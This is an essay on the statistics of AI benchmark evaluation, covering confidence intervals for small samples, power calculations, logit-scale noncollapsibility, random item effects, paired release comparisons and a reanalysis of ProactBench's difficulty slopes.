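Most published error bars are in percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report a standard error beside every score, using √(p(1 − p)/n) for pass/fail questions. He also recommended comparing two models question by question, because much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels if the models tend to fail the same ones. In his fictional example of two models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. The standard error of their difference is 1.0 points if the scores are treated as independent (own calculation) and 0.7 points if they are paired.

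Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation for small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the experiment five times. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

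The shortfall is a modest 2.5 points on average across all success rates, but it is larger at some rates. At a true rate of 2 percent and 100 attempts, 13 percent of evaluations contain no successes. The standard formula then gives an error of zero and a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. As a result, the formula's intervals contain the true rate only about 87 percent of the time. When scores are very low or very high, the intervals can also extend below 0 or above 100 percent.

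Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 0 to 3.7 percent. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. After k successes in n attempts, the success rate then has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

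The Bayesian method also works for comparing two releases on the logit scale. An evaluator draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the releases' beta distributions, calculates the difference in logits for each pair and takes the middle 95 percent of the differences. Bowyer and colleagues did this for the odds ratio, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at every sample size. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative, were too wide in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test the logit formula 1/√(np(1 − p)), but it is also a large-sample approximation and can't be calculated when a release has no successes or no failures.

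When a cell has no successes, no method can reliably determine how low the true success rate is. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.1 to 16 percent, or from −6.7 to −1.65 logits. The upper end reflects the 20 failures, but the lower end comes almost entirely from the prior, because 20 failures are fully compatible with a success rate of one in a million.

*QuantEval* (2026), a test of financial skills, uses Wilson intervals for its 60 coding tasks and the normal approximation for its two larger sets of 660 and 855 questions. This is sensible, although the normal approximation is also unreliable for large sets when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates intervals and significance tests from evaluation results, includes a reanalysis of a public comparison of several models. About a third of the gaps between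 neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Those neighbours may still differ in ability, but the evaluation was too small to show it.

### How many attempts are enough?

An evaluator can calculate the necessary number of attempts in advance. The usual target is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change with a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For a change of d logits from a rate p1 to a rate p2, each release needs about

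n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ 1/(p1(1 − p1)) + 1/(p2(1 − p2)) ] / d²

independent attempts. The table applies this to a failure rate that falls by 0.5 logits.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change in points | Attempts per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 260 |
| 20% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 470 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 | 880 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.8 | 4,200 |

The same numbers apply to success rates that fall from these starting points, so detecting a 0.5-logit fall from 2 percent takes about 16 times as many attempts as detecting one from 50 percent. Detecting a 0.5-logit rise from 2 percent takes fewer attempts, about 2,600, because a rise produces more successes to count.

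Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives similar figures for safety tests. Detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, or 0.70 logits (own calculation), takes 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 adversarial prompts, has only 22.6 percent power to detect a drop of that size. An evaluator who finds no significant improvement with so few prompts has learned very little. Kaur assumed the 1 percent starting rate instead of measuring it, and published rates for leading models are scarce, so the exact power figure is less certain than the conclusion that hundreds of prompts are too few.

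Miller calculated that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap with 80 percent power. His example assumes a paired comparison, moderately correlated scores and no randomness in the models' answers. In logits, a three-point gap is 0.12 between 50 and 53 percent but 0.95 between 2 and 5 percent (own calculation). In another of his examples, a test of 198 questions, each answered once, can detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more, which is over half a logit for a model near 50 percent.

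Studies can also understate the smallest detectable gap. *Music I Care About* (2026), a test of how well models perceive music, drew ten random subsets of its questions at each of several sizes and looked for the smallest gap that was significant between every pair of models. That gap was 30 points with 15 questions, 8 with 150 and 2 with 1,500. However, each significance test used the results of all ten subsets, so a developer with a single set of 150 questions can't expect to detect a gap of 8 points. For two independent runs of 150 attempts with success rates near 50 percent, the gap would have to be about 16 points for 80 percent power (own calculation).

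Interactions take even more attempts to detect. To detect a difference of 0.5 logits between the gains on two difficulty levels, an evaluator needs about 500 attempts in each of the four cells if all success rates are near 50 percent, and several times as many if the rates on one level are close to 0 or 100 percent. Few evaluations have cells that large, especially if they split each model's results as finely as *ProactBench* does. Pooling many releases or testing only for a steady change of slope can reduce the number of attempts needed per cell.

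### After zero failures

If a release never fails in n attempts, its failure rate isn't necessarily zero, but it is probably low. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur calculates that no harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the rate of harmful answers, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14 percent.

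The half-count correction is misleading here. With no failures in 100 attempts, the corrected logit of the failure rate is −5.3, and with none in 1,000 it is −7.6. The second release appears 2.3 logits safer only because it was tested more times. Upper limits on the failure rate, 3 percent for the first release and 0.3 percent for the second, describe the same results without implying a measured improvement.

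A clean result should change an evaluator's mind more when failures would otherwise be more common. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate (own calculation), which is substantial evidence. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely, because even a model with the higher rate would produce a clean run 59 percent of the time.

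If two releases made the same number of attempts and failures are rare, it is simple to test whether a newer release with no failures improved on the older one. If their true failure rates were equal, each failure would be equally likely to come from either release. Four failures would then all come from the older release about one time in 16, and a two-sided test doubles that probability to allow for the opposite result. The older release needs at least six failures for the improvement to be significant at the 5 percent level, whether each release made 200 attempts or 20,000.

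## What happens when items within a level differ?

Suppose a difficulty level contains two items. A release solves one in 90 percent of attempts and the other in 10 percent, so it averages 50 percent. Its successor gains 1 logit on each item. The two success rates rise to 96.1 and 23.2 percent, and their average rises to 59.6 percent, a gain of only 0.39 logits. If both items had started at 50 percent, the same improvement would have raised both to 73.1 percent, and the average would have gained 1 logit.

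The discrepancy arises because the logit of an average generally differs from the average of the logits. A gain of 1 logit raises a success rate of 50 percent by 23 percentage points, but it raises a rate of 90 percent by only 6 points and a rate of 10 percent by 13. The average of the 90 and 10 percent items therefore rises from 50 percent by less than 10 points, or only 0.4 logits. An evaluator comparing the mixed level with the uniform one would find an interaction of −0.61 logits and might conclude that progress was uneven, although every item improved by 1 logit.

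The distortion also changes from release to release. If three more releases each gain 1 logit on both items, the average climbs from 59.6 to 71.8, 84.3 and 92.8 percent. Including the earlier release, the level's logit gains are 0.39, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.88, so steady progress looks like acceleration. By the last release, almost all the remaining failures are on the harder item, so the level's logit rises nearly as fast as that item's.

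### How much a gain shrinks

Real levels contain many items. Suppose their difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ logits, and let x be a release's logit on the median item. The average success rate has no exact formula, but Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) gave a widely used approximation:

logit of the average ≈ x / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

A shift of 1 logit on every item therefore moves the level by only 1/√(1 + 0.346σ²).

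The approximation comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal one. A success rate with logit x is close to the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below 0.588x, where 0.588 is 1/1.7 and 1.7 is the conversion factor in some versions of the two-parameter model. Averaging a normal curve over a normal distribution of difficulties with standard deviation σ gives another normal curve, which is flatter by a factor of √(1 + 0.588²σ²), or √(1 + 0.346σ²). Converting back to logits leaves this factor unchanged.

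| Spread of difficulty (σ) | Middle two thirds of items, if the median item is at 50% | Apparent gain per true logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% to 62% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 12% to 88% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 5% to 95% | 0.49 |

If every level has the same spread, all the gaps between releases shrink by about the same factor and parallel lines stay roughly parallel. The equal-slope assumption may fail when the spread differs between levels. Suppose a release gains 1.5 logits on every item, but the spread σ is 0.5 on the easy level and 3 on the hard one. The easy level as a whole then gains 1.44 logits and the hard level 0.74. Spreads could easily differ like this if the hardest level contains everything above some threshold, from slightly harder tasks to nearly impossible ones.

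The shrinkage is small when successes or failures are rare on every item. A logit difference is then close to the logarithm of a ratio of rates, and averaging preserves such ratios. If a release halves the failure rate on every item, it also halves the average failure rate, however much the items differ. A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that failures are rare on every item, because a rate of 2 percent may mean that the model fails occasionally on every item or always on one item in 50. An improvement of 1 logit on every item would change the average much less in the second case.

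### Shrinkage without confounding

Epidemiologists call this problem noncollapsibility, and they encountered it when combining odds ratios from different groups of patients. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, give an example with two equally large groups. The table adapts it to an older and a newer release that attempt the same two groups of items equally often.

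| Items | Older release | Newer release | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 60% | 80% | 20 | 2.67 |
| Harder half | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.67 |
| All items | 40% | 60% | 20 | 2.25 |

The newer release is 0.98 logits ahead on each half of the items but only 0.81 ahead on all items together (own calculation). Both releases attempted the same mixture of items, so the gap between these figures is not due to confounding, in which some other difference between the compared groups is mixed into the effect. There would be confounding if the newer release had received easier items. Greenland and colleagues regard neither figure as biased. The 0.81 logits correspond to an odds ratio of 2.25, which correctly describes the change in the overall odds but should not be read as the change on each item.

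The two problems can also cancel out. If the older release had made 1,000 attempts on the easier items and 1,500 on the harder ones, its overall rate would have been 36 percent instead of 40. The overall odds ratio would then be 2.67, the same as in each half, even though the newer release had an easier mix of items. An overall odds ratio that matches the separate ones therefore does not prove that a comparison is fair.

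Percentage points don't have this problem, as the table's gain of 20 points in every row shows. Greenland and colleagues cite Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi (1984) for the general result that, if the groups are equally represented on both sides, effects measured as differences or ratios of averages stay the same when the groups are pooled, but effects on most other scales do not. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) uses the same work to show that ordinary measurements with normal errors and Poisson counts don't have the problem, but pass/fail outcomes analysed on the logit scale do.

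If all items gain equally on the logit scale, pooling them makes the gain look smaller but doesn't change its sign. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), noncollapsibility pulls the odds ratio towards 1, which means no effect, but never past it. When there is no effect, the pooled and separate odds ratios are all exactly 1, as *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) points out. The shrinkage grows as the groups' baseline rates move apart. In an example in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment adds 1 logit in each of two groups, whose untreated rates are about 18 and 62 percent, and the pooled effect is 0.791 logits.

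A change in the mixture can even create a trend. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) simulated 100 medical datasets of 10,000 people each, with a constant treatment effect of 1 logit. As people dropped out selectively, the composition of the remaining group changed, and so did the odds ratio estimated by a simple logistic regression. Retiring benchmark items once most models solve them would be equivalent. Even if both releases in each consecutive pair were tested on the same items, the pooled gain could drift from one pair to the next because the spread of difficulty had changed.

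### Fixed items, sampled items and repeated attempts

Differences between items also affect the size of the error bars. Suppose a level has m items, a release attempts each one r times, and the average success rate is p. Let V be the variance of the items' true success rates. The correct error bar depends on whether the evaluator is drawing conclusions about these particular items or about the larger pool they came from.

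If the items are fixed, only the luck of each attempt matters. The variance of the observed success rate is

(p(1 − p) − V) / (mr)

The usual binomial formula omits V, so it gives intervals that are too wide. An attempt at an item with a success rate of 90 or 10 percent is more predictable than an attempt at one with a rate of 50 percent. A level split evenly between 90 and 10 percent items therefore produces less noise than a level where every item has a 50 percent rate, even though both average 50 percent.

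If the items are a random sample, the draw of items adds V/m, and the total becomes

(p(1 − p) + (r − 1)V) / (mr)

V drops out when each item is attempted only once, and the binomial formula is then exactly right. If items are attempted repeatedly, the formula gives an interval that is too narrow, because it treats five attempts at one item as if they were attempts at five different items.

The next table compares the three formulas for 40 items with five attempts each. Half of the items have a success rate of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, so V is 0.16.

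| Method | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Fixed items | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Sampled items | 6.7 | 0.27 |

The binomial error is too large for a claim about these 40 items and about half the necessary size for a claim about similar items. Unlimited attempts at the same 40 items would reduce the sampled-items error only to 6.3 points, while one attempt at each of 200 different items would reduce it to 3.5. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeated attempts add no information, but the binomial error still shrinks with each one.

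Items can also come in clusters, such as several questions about one text. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study of how many instructions a model can follow at once, cites Miller's finding that correcting for this clustering can make standard errors about three times as large. On the reading test DROP, the factor was 3.05.

Miller recommends comparing results question by question, which cancels most of the error from sampling items. In the opening example, the newer release gains 6 points on one kind of item and 13 on the other. With 40 sampled items, divided equally between the two kinds on average, chance variation in the mix adds an error of 6.3 points to the older release's score but only 0.6 points to the gain. Evaluators lose this advantage if they store only each release's total.

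### Floors and ceilings

The most extreme differences arise when models can pass some items without any skill and can't pass others at all. Suppose that a share c of a level's items always succeeds, a share 1 − d always fails, and the remaining items have a success rate of s. The observed rate is

p = c + (d − c)s

The floor c is the lowest possible rate and the ceiling d is the highest. Solving for s gives

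s = (p − c) / (d − c)

and the corresponding failure rate is

1 − s = (d − p) / (d − c)

The denominators cancel when the first is divided by the second, which leaves the adjusted logit:

logit(s) = ln( (p − c) / (d − p) )

The fraction (p − c)/(d − p) is already an odds, so it needs only a logarithm. Applying the logit function would convert it to odds a second time. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives the ordinary logit, and setting only d = 1 gives the earlier correction for guessing. The formula is the same whether the floor comes from lucky answers or from a separate group of very easy items.

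An unnoticed ceiling on scores makes late progress seem to stop. Suppose 40 percent of the items are unsolvable because of faulty answer keys, and a release gains 1 logit on the rest. If its success rate on the sound items rises from 50 to 73.1 percent, its overall score rises from 30 to 43.9 percent, or by 0.60 logits. If it rises from 90 to 96.1 percent, the overall score rises from 54 to 57.6 percent, or by only 0.15 logits. An unnoticed floor makes early progress look smaller in the same way. Suppose each item has four answer options and a release guesses at random when it can't solve one. If the share of items it can solve rises from 5 to 12.5 percent, its skill rises by 1.0 logit, but its raw score rises by only 0.26.

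Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, makes both adjustments before it combines 59 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where a benchmark's error rate is known, the highest attainable score counts as one. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent in Tier 4, so the highest attainable scores were 57 and 60 percent. A raw score of 30 percent on Tier 4 becomes 50 percent, and its logit rises from −0.85 to 0 (own calculation). If a model has taken both the old and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the score from the corrected version.

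This last rule is sensible because small errors have large effects on the adjusted logit near the ceiling. Suppose a release scores 55 percent in 200 attempts and the ceiling is 60 percent. The adjusted logit is 2.40, with a standard error of 0.77, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary logit. If the true ceiling were 57 percent, the adjusted logit would be 3.31, so a three-point error in the ceiling would shift the result by more than one standard error. The adjustment also assumes that no model can pass a faulty item, but a model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key. Epoch also takes each model's highest score across settings, such as the amount of thinking allowed. This makes the problem worse, because a point gained by luck raises the adjusted logit most near the ceiling.

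Scores can also fall outside the limits, where the formula is undefined. Weak models, for example, sometimes score below the guessing rate, by chance or because the wrong options are tempting. As with zero cells, fitting the counts directly with c and d in the regression is safer than transforming each score.

### Items that suit some models better than others

So far, every item has had one difficulty for all models. Luo and colleagues tested how far this is from the truth. They used the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, as recorded by a public leaderboard, and added a third term to the Rasch model:

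logit(p) = ability − difficulty − distance

The fitting procedure places every model and item on a two-dimensional map. The farther a model is from an item, the lower the predicted logit. Items near each other tend to suit the same models.

Luo and colleagues found that neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its answer, then rescaled the result so that 0 meant no more agreement than chance and 1 meant complete agreement. The value was 0.96 for yes/no items and 0.37 for items whose answers were letters. One logic task shows why the yes/no value was so high. BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their success rates were 48.8 and 51.2 percent, or 0.10 logits apart (own calculation), although their results differed on every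 item.

Part of the pattern comes from how evaluators score the answers. In a second experiment, 18 models answered 2,399 items from four benchmarks under the same prompt. The scoring software compared the probabilities of either the full answer texts or only the labels, such as A and B. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly under label scoring, by 0.06 for 17 of the models (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.09) and by 0.09 with the eighteenth included. A simple preference for certain letters doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers reassigned the labels, the models chose the same option 57 percent of the time and the same label only 19 percent of the time. However, the options kept their positions, so a preference for a position could have contributed to the 57 percent.

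They then estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with certain answers. This tendency raised the average logit of the small Phi model by 0.84 and lowered that of the larger DeepSeek model by 1.30. The two models had almost identical raw scores, but excluding the tendency moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. Half the models moved at least 61 places.

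The second experiment suggests that the adjusted ranking may not be closer to true ability. A similar adjustment there should have brought the label-scored ranking closer to the text-scored one, but the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88 among the 17 models. The interactions are still more than noise. In a separate test with 100 models, adding the distance term improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials. Those predictions covered only models and items already in the dataset, so they can't show whether the same map would apply to new releases.

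These results mean that a level's average gain on the logit scale can hide large gains on some items and losses on others. Better estimates of item difficulty don't solve this problem, because an item that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

### Random item effects

The most general remedy is to model the differences between items. A random-effects model gives each item its own deviation u from the difficulty of its level:

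logit(p) = ability − level difficulty − u

In the model, the deviations u follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The evaluator estimates σ rather than fitting a separate u for every item, because with few attempts per item those separate estimates would be very noisy.

An analysis has five steps:

1. Record the result of every attempt together with its item, its level and its release, not just the total for each cell.
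2. For trial values of the abilities, the level difficulties and σ, calculate the probability of all the results on one item for many possible values of u, and average these probabilities over the normal distribution.
3. Multiply the averages for all items and search for the trial values that make the product as large as possible.
4. Read off the difference between two abilities. It is the gain on an item of any given difficulty, without the shrinkage that pooling causes.
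5. Test the equal-slope assumption with interaction terms, as in the Rasch model.

Giving each level its own σ protects the test in the last step against differences in spread. Luo's results suggest going further and letting each item have its own gain as well as its own difficulty. The standard error then reflects how much the gains vary among the sampled items. Without item-specific gains, a few items with unusually large gains would count as strong evidence about the whole level.

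Estimating σ for the random effects requires several attempts per item or results from several releases. If a single release attempts each item once, the data look the same whether every item has a 50 percent chance of success or half the items always succeed and half always fail. The method also assumes that the item effects are roughly normally distributed. A block of unsolvable items violates that assumption, so the analyst should remove known faulty items first or include a ceiling on the success rate.

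### The typical item and the average

A random-effects model describes an item of typical difficulty, and a benchmark score describes the average over all items. Kutomanov shows how much care it takes to move between the two. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, lists of rules for replacing words in meaningless text. A program checked each of 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests. Because some requests were harder than others, he gave each one a random shift b with variance σ²:

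logit(p) = effect of the load + b

The load includes the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words that need replacing. Its estimated effects apply to the median request, for which b is zero. For example, each doubling of the number of rules lowers the log-odds of success by 0.43 for a request of fixed difficulty. The success rate over all requests would change by less on the logit scale.

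Kutomanov wanted to know how many rules the model can handle before its success rate over all requests falls to 95 percent. If all requests were equally hard, this would happen when the logit fell to ln 19, or 2.94. When difficulty varies, the median request needs a higher logit, because the hardest requests lower the average. If σ were 2, for example, the median request would need a logit of about 4.4, which is a success rate of 98.8 percent (own calculation). At a target of 50 percent, the threshold is zero whatever the spread, because the hard and easy requests balance out.

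After this correction, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules at the 95 percent level, and 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. People who deploy the model need these figures because users also send atypical requests. Testing whether a new release improved equally on easy and hard items requires the effects for the typical item instead. Comparing one release's typical item with another's average would show a difference even if the models were identical.

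### Paired comparison of two releases

If two releases attempted the same items, an evaluator can measure the gain without assuming anything about how difficulty is distributed. Consider an item that each release attempted once. The odds that only the newer release succeeded, as opposed to only the older one, are

(odds of newer × 1) / (odds of older × 1) = e^gain

because the item's difficulty multiplies both odds equally and cancels, just as the person did in Rasch's comparison of two items. Items that both releases solved or both failed carry no information about the gain. If N items were solved only by the newer release and O only by the older one, the estimate is

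gain = ln(N / O)

with a standard error of √(1/N + 1/O).

The method should recover the true gain of 1 logit when applied to 200 items like those at the start of this section, half with a 90 percent success rate and half with a 10 percent success rate. Typical results would be as follows.

| | Newer release succeeds | Newer release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Older release succeeds** | 89 | 11 |
| **Older release fails** | 30 | 70 |

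The older release solves 100 items and the newer one solves 119, a gain of 0.38 logits when computed from the totals. The paired estimate of the gain is ln(30/11), or 1.00 logits, with a standard error of 0.35.

Conditional logistic regression extends this method to repeated attempts. For each item, it takes the combined number of successes of both releases as given and asks how they are divided between the two. If the newer release had k of the successes, the probability of that division is proportional to

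(ways to choose k of its attempts) × (ways to choose the rest from the older release's attempts) × e^(gain × k)

The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all items and finds the gain that maximizes the product. As before, items on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed drop out. Adding terms that let the gain differ between difficulty levels tests the equal-slope assumption directly.

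Ordinary logistic regression with a separate difficulty for every item is simpler, but it badly overestimates the gain when there are few attempts per item. With one attempt per release on each item, it estimates the gain as twice ln(N/O), or 2.0 logits in the example. On each item that only one release solved, the regression places the difficulty halfway between the two abilities, so each release is only half the gain away from it. The estimated gain has to double to match the observed division of successes. More items don't help, because each adds another difficulty to estimate.

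Luo and colleagues report that Phi and DeepSeek both solved 2,167 items, neither solved 1,436, only Phi solved 1,086 and only DeepSeek solved 1,072. The paired estimate is 0.013 logits in Phi's favour, with a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to 0.10 (own calculation). This is an average over tasks on which one model or the other leads by more than a logit, so the narrow interval does not show that the models are equal on each task. The average hides these leads because the paired method removes differences in difficulty between items but not differences in the gain from one model to the other.

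### A common odds ratio and a test of whether it is common

The Mantel-Haenszel method, named after two American statisticians, needs no iterative fitting and can be worked out by hand. The evaluator sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty and counts successes and failures in each group. For a group with T attempts in total, the evaluator calculates two products:

A = (newer successes × older failures) / T

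B = (newer failures × older successes) / T

The common odds ratio is the sum of A over all groups divided by the sum of B. Suppose each release in the example adapted from Greenland and colleagues made 100 attempts on each half. On the easier half, A is 80 × 40/200, or 16, and B is 20 × 60/200, or 6. The harder half gives the same two values, so the common odds ratio is 32/12, or 2.67, compared with 2.25 from the pooled totals. The method also corrects for confounding by group, because it compares the releases only within each group. If every group is a single item with one attempt per release, the result is N/O, the same as in the paired comparison.

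The method works even when one release has no successes or no failures in a group, as long as the sums are not zero. It therefore doesn't need the half-count correction and is suitable for levels with many small groups of items.

A single odds ratio is a good summary only if the gain is about the same in all groups. The Breslow-Day test checks this. For each group, the evaluator holds the totals fixed and calculates how many successes the newer release should have had if the common odds ratio applied exactly. The difference between the observed and expected number is squared and divided by its variance, which is

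1 / (1/e1 + 1/e2 + 1/e3 + 1/e4)

where e1 to e4 are the expected successes and failures of both releases. If the gains are equal, the sum over all groups approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With difficulty levels as the groups, this is a test of equal slopes for two releases.

Suppose the newer release had succeeded on only 30 of its 100 harder attempts instead of 40. The odds ratios would be 2.67 on the easier half and 1.71 on the harder half, an interaction of −0.44 logits, and the common odds ratio would be 2.15. Under that common ratio, the newer release would be expected to succeed 77.9 times on the easier half, against 80 observed, and 32.0 times on the harder half, against 30. The test statistic is 0.91, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the two odds ratios were truly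 equal. 100 attempts per cell are therefore too few to reliably detect an interaction of this size.

The choice of groups matters more than the formula. If a group still mixes very easy and very hard items, its odds ratio will be too close to 1, and averaging over groups can't correct that. If some groups are more mixed than others, a Breslow-Day test with enough attempts will show unequal gains even when the gain in log-odds is the same on every item. Smaller groups reduce this problem, but the test needs a reasonable number of expected successes and failures in each group, so it can't use single items with one attempt per release. Evaluators should also sort the items by other models' results. If they use the older release's results, the "hard" group will include items that release failed by chance, and the newer release will seem to gain most there even if nothing has changed.

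## Do measured models show equal slopes?

Measured models have roughly equal slopes for some groupings of items and clearly unequal slopes for others. The most direct test is in *ProactBench*, which reports roughly parallel lines for 16 language models across 24 styles of user behaviour. The cells are too small to confirm this, and the same models' lines cross when items are grouped by stage of conversation instead. BRIDGE and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which both combine many benchmarks, do not assume equal slopes. BRIDGE estimates a separate slope for each task, and the Epoch index estimates one for each benchmark.

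### ProactBench's 24 user styles

In each ProactBench conversation, a simulated user asks for help and mentions details in passing, such as a colleague who is away this week. At certain turns, a language model acting as judge checks whether the response makes use of what those details imply. The 198 conversations contain 624 scored turns of three types:

- 201 early turns, which the paper calls Emergent, require the model to infer a need from one detail.
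- 232 middle turns (Critical) require it to combine several details.
- 191 closing turns (Recovery) require it to add something useful after the user has signalled that the task is finished.

Each model answers the same turns once, after the same conversation histories. The slope analysis counts only full passes as successes, so partial credit counts as failure.

The difficulty levels are 24 communication styles, which combine traits such as talkative, blunt or questioning. For each model and style, the developers calculated a logit with the half-count correction. They took the average of the 16 models' logits on a style as its difficulty, and fitted a straight line for each model m across the styles c:

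logit of m on c = a + b × (average logit on c)

The intercept a describes the model's overall ability, and b is its difficulty slope. When the user becomes harder to help, the log-odds of success fall more than the average model's if the slope is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

The developers wanted to know whether the closing turns require a separate ability. In percentages, that ability seems to appear suddenly in large models, because the smallest models pass almost none of these turns while the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passes 37.2 percent. If models differed only in overall ability, their lines would be parallel on the logit scale.

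The paper describes the models' lines as approximately parallel for all turns together, for early turns and for closing turns. The standard deviation of the slopes is at most 0.27 in each of these groups, compared with 0.36 for middle turns. On closing turns, GPT-5.5 has a slope of only 0.84, while several strong competitors have slopes above 1.2. The paper's interpretation is that GPT-5.5's lead holds up with difficult users, and that the model follows a different policy rather than just having more ability.

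A standard deviation of 0.27 is fairly large. If the average model's logits on two styles differ by 2, a model with a slope of 0.73 would lose 1.46 logits between them and one with a slope of 1.27 would lose 2.54, so the gap between these two models would change by 1.08 logits (own calculation). The fitted slopes would be evidence against the equal-slope assumption if they were exact, but they are far from exact.

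### How much of the spread is noise?

The slopes have to average 1 because the difficulty scale is the average of the models' own logits. Averaging the 16 fitted lines gives the average model plotted against itself, which is a line with slope 1. Rasch software has a similar constraint. Winsteps' *Item discrimination or slope estimation* notes that the estimation usually forces the items' average slope to be near 1. The ProactBench slopes can therefore only show how models differ from one another. If weak models have slopes below 1 for some technical reason, the other models' slopes must average above 1.

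The cells are small. Each style has between 3 and 13 conversations, with an average of 26 scored turns, or about 8 of each type. With 8 attempts and a success rate of 50 percent, a logit has a standard error of 0.71.

The paper gives no standard errors for the slopes, but they follow from its table of slopes and R² values. R² is the share of the variation in a model's logits that its line accounts for. For a line through 24 points,

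standard error of b = |b| × √( (1 − R²) / (22R²) )

GPT-5.5 has an R² of 0.51 on closing turns, so the standard error of its slope is 0.18 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.48 to 1.20. Because that interval includes the average slope of 1, the data don't show that GPT-5.5's performance is unusually uniform across styles.

The next table compares the spread of the 16 models' slopes with their typical standard error, calculated as the root mean square of the 16 standard errors (own calculations from the published slopes and R² values).

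| Scored turns | Standard deviation of slopes | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Early | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Closing | 0.27 | 0.19 |

For all turns together, noise alone could produce the whole spread in slopes. Within each type of turn, the spread is larger than the noise, and subtracting the squared errors from the variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.2. The true slopes may therefore differ somewhat, but part of the excess comes from the method.

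Two models, Llama-3.2-8B (0.52) and Llama-4-Maverick (0.64), have closing-turn slopes more than three standard errors below 1. Their pass rates correspond to two and four successes in 191 turns, so Llama-3.2-8B had no successes in at least 22 of the 24 styles. When a style has no successes, its corrected logit depends only on the number of turns. The logit is −1.95 after 3 failures and −3.30 after 13, so a style with few turns looks easier than one with many. The same distortion affects every weak model and therefore the average. This shared distortion probably explains much of Llama-3.2-8B's R² of 0.49, which is surprisingly high for a model that almost never succeeded.

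GPT-5.5's slope on middle turns is the clearest sign of a real difference. At 1.82, with a standard error of 0.25, it is the steepest of the 64 slopes in the table. GPT-5.5 passes 75 percent of these turns, so a lack of successes can't explain the result. The four weakest models have an average slope of 0.56 on these turns, which forces the other 12 to average 1.15, but 1.82 is still well above that. The steepest of so many estimates is likely to be exaggerated by chance, but this one still fits poorly with the idea that GPT-5.5 is generally less sensitive to user style.

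The comparison between GPT-5.5 and its competitors on closing turns is also weaker than it looks. The developers' list of strong models with steep slopes includes Kimi-K2.6, which passes only 7.4 percent of closing turns, but omits DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has the third-highest pass rate (18.3 percent) and a slope of 0.97. The five models with the highest pass rates after GPT-5.5 have an average slope of 1.20, which is 0.36 higher than GPT-5.5's (standard error about 0.20, own calculation).

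All these standard errors are approximate. The formula treats each style's difficulty as exactly known, although it is an average of noisy logits. Each model contributes a sixteenth of that average, so its own noise appears on both sides of its regression. The fit also gives a style with three conversations as much weight as one with 13.

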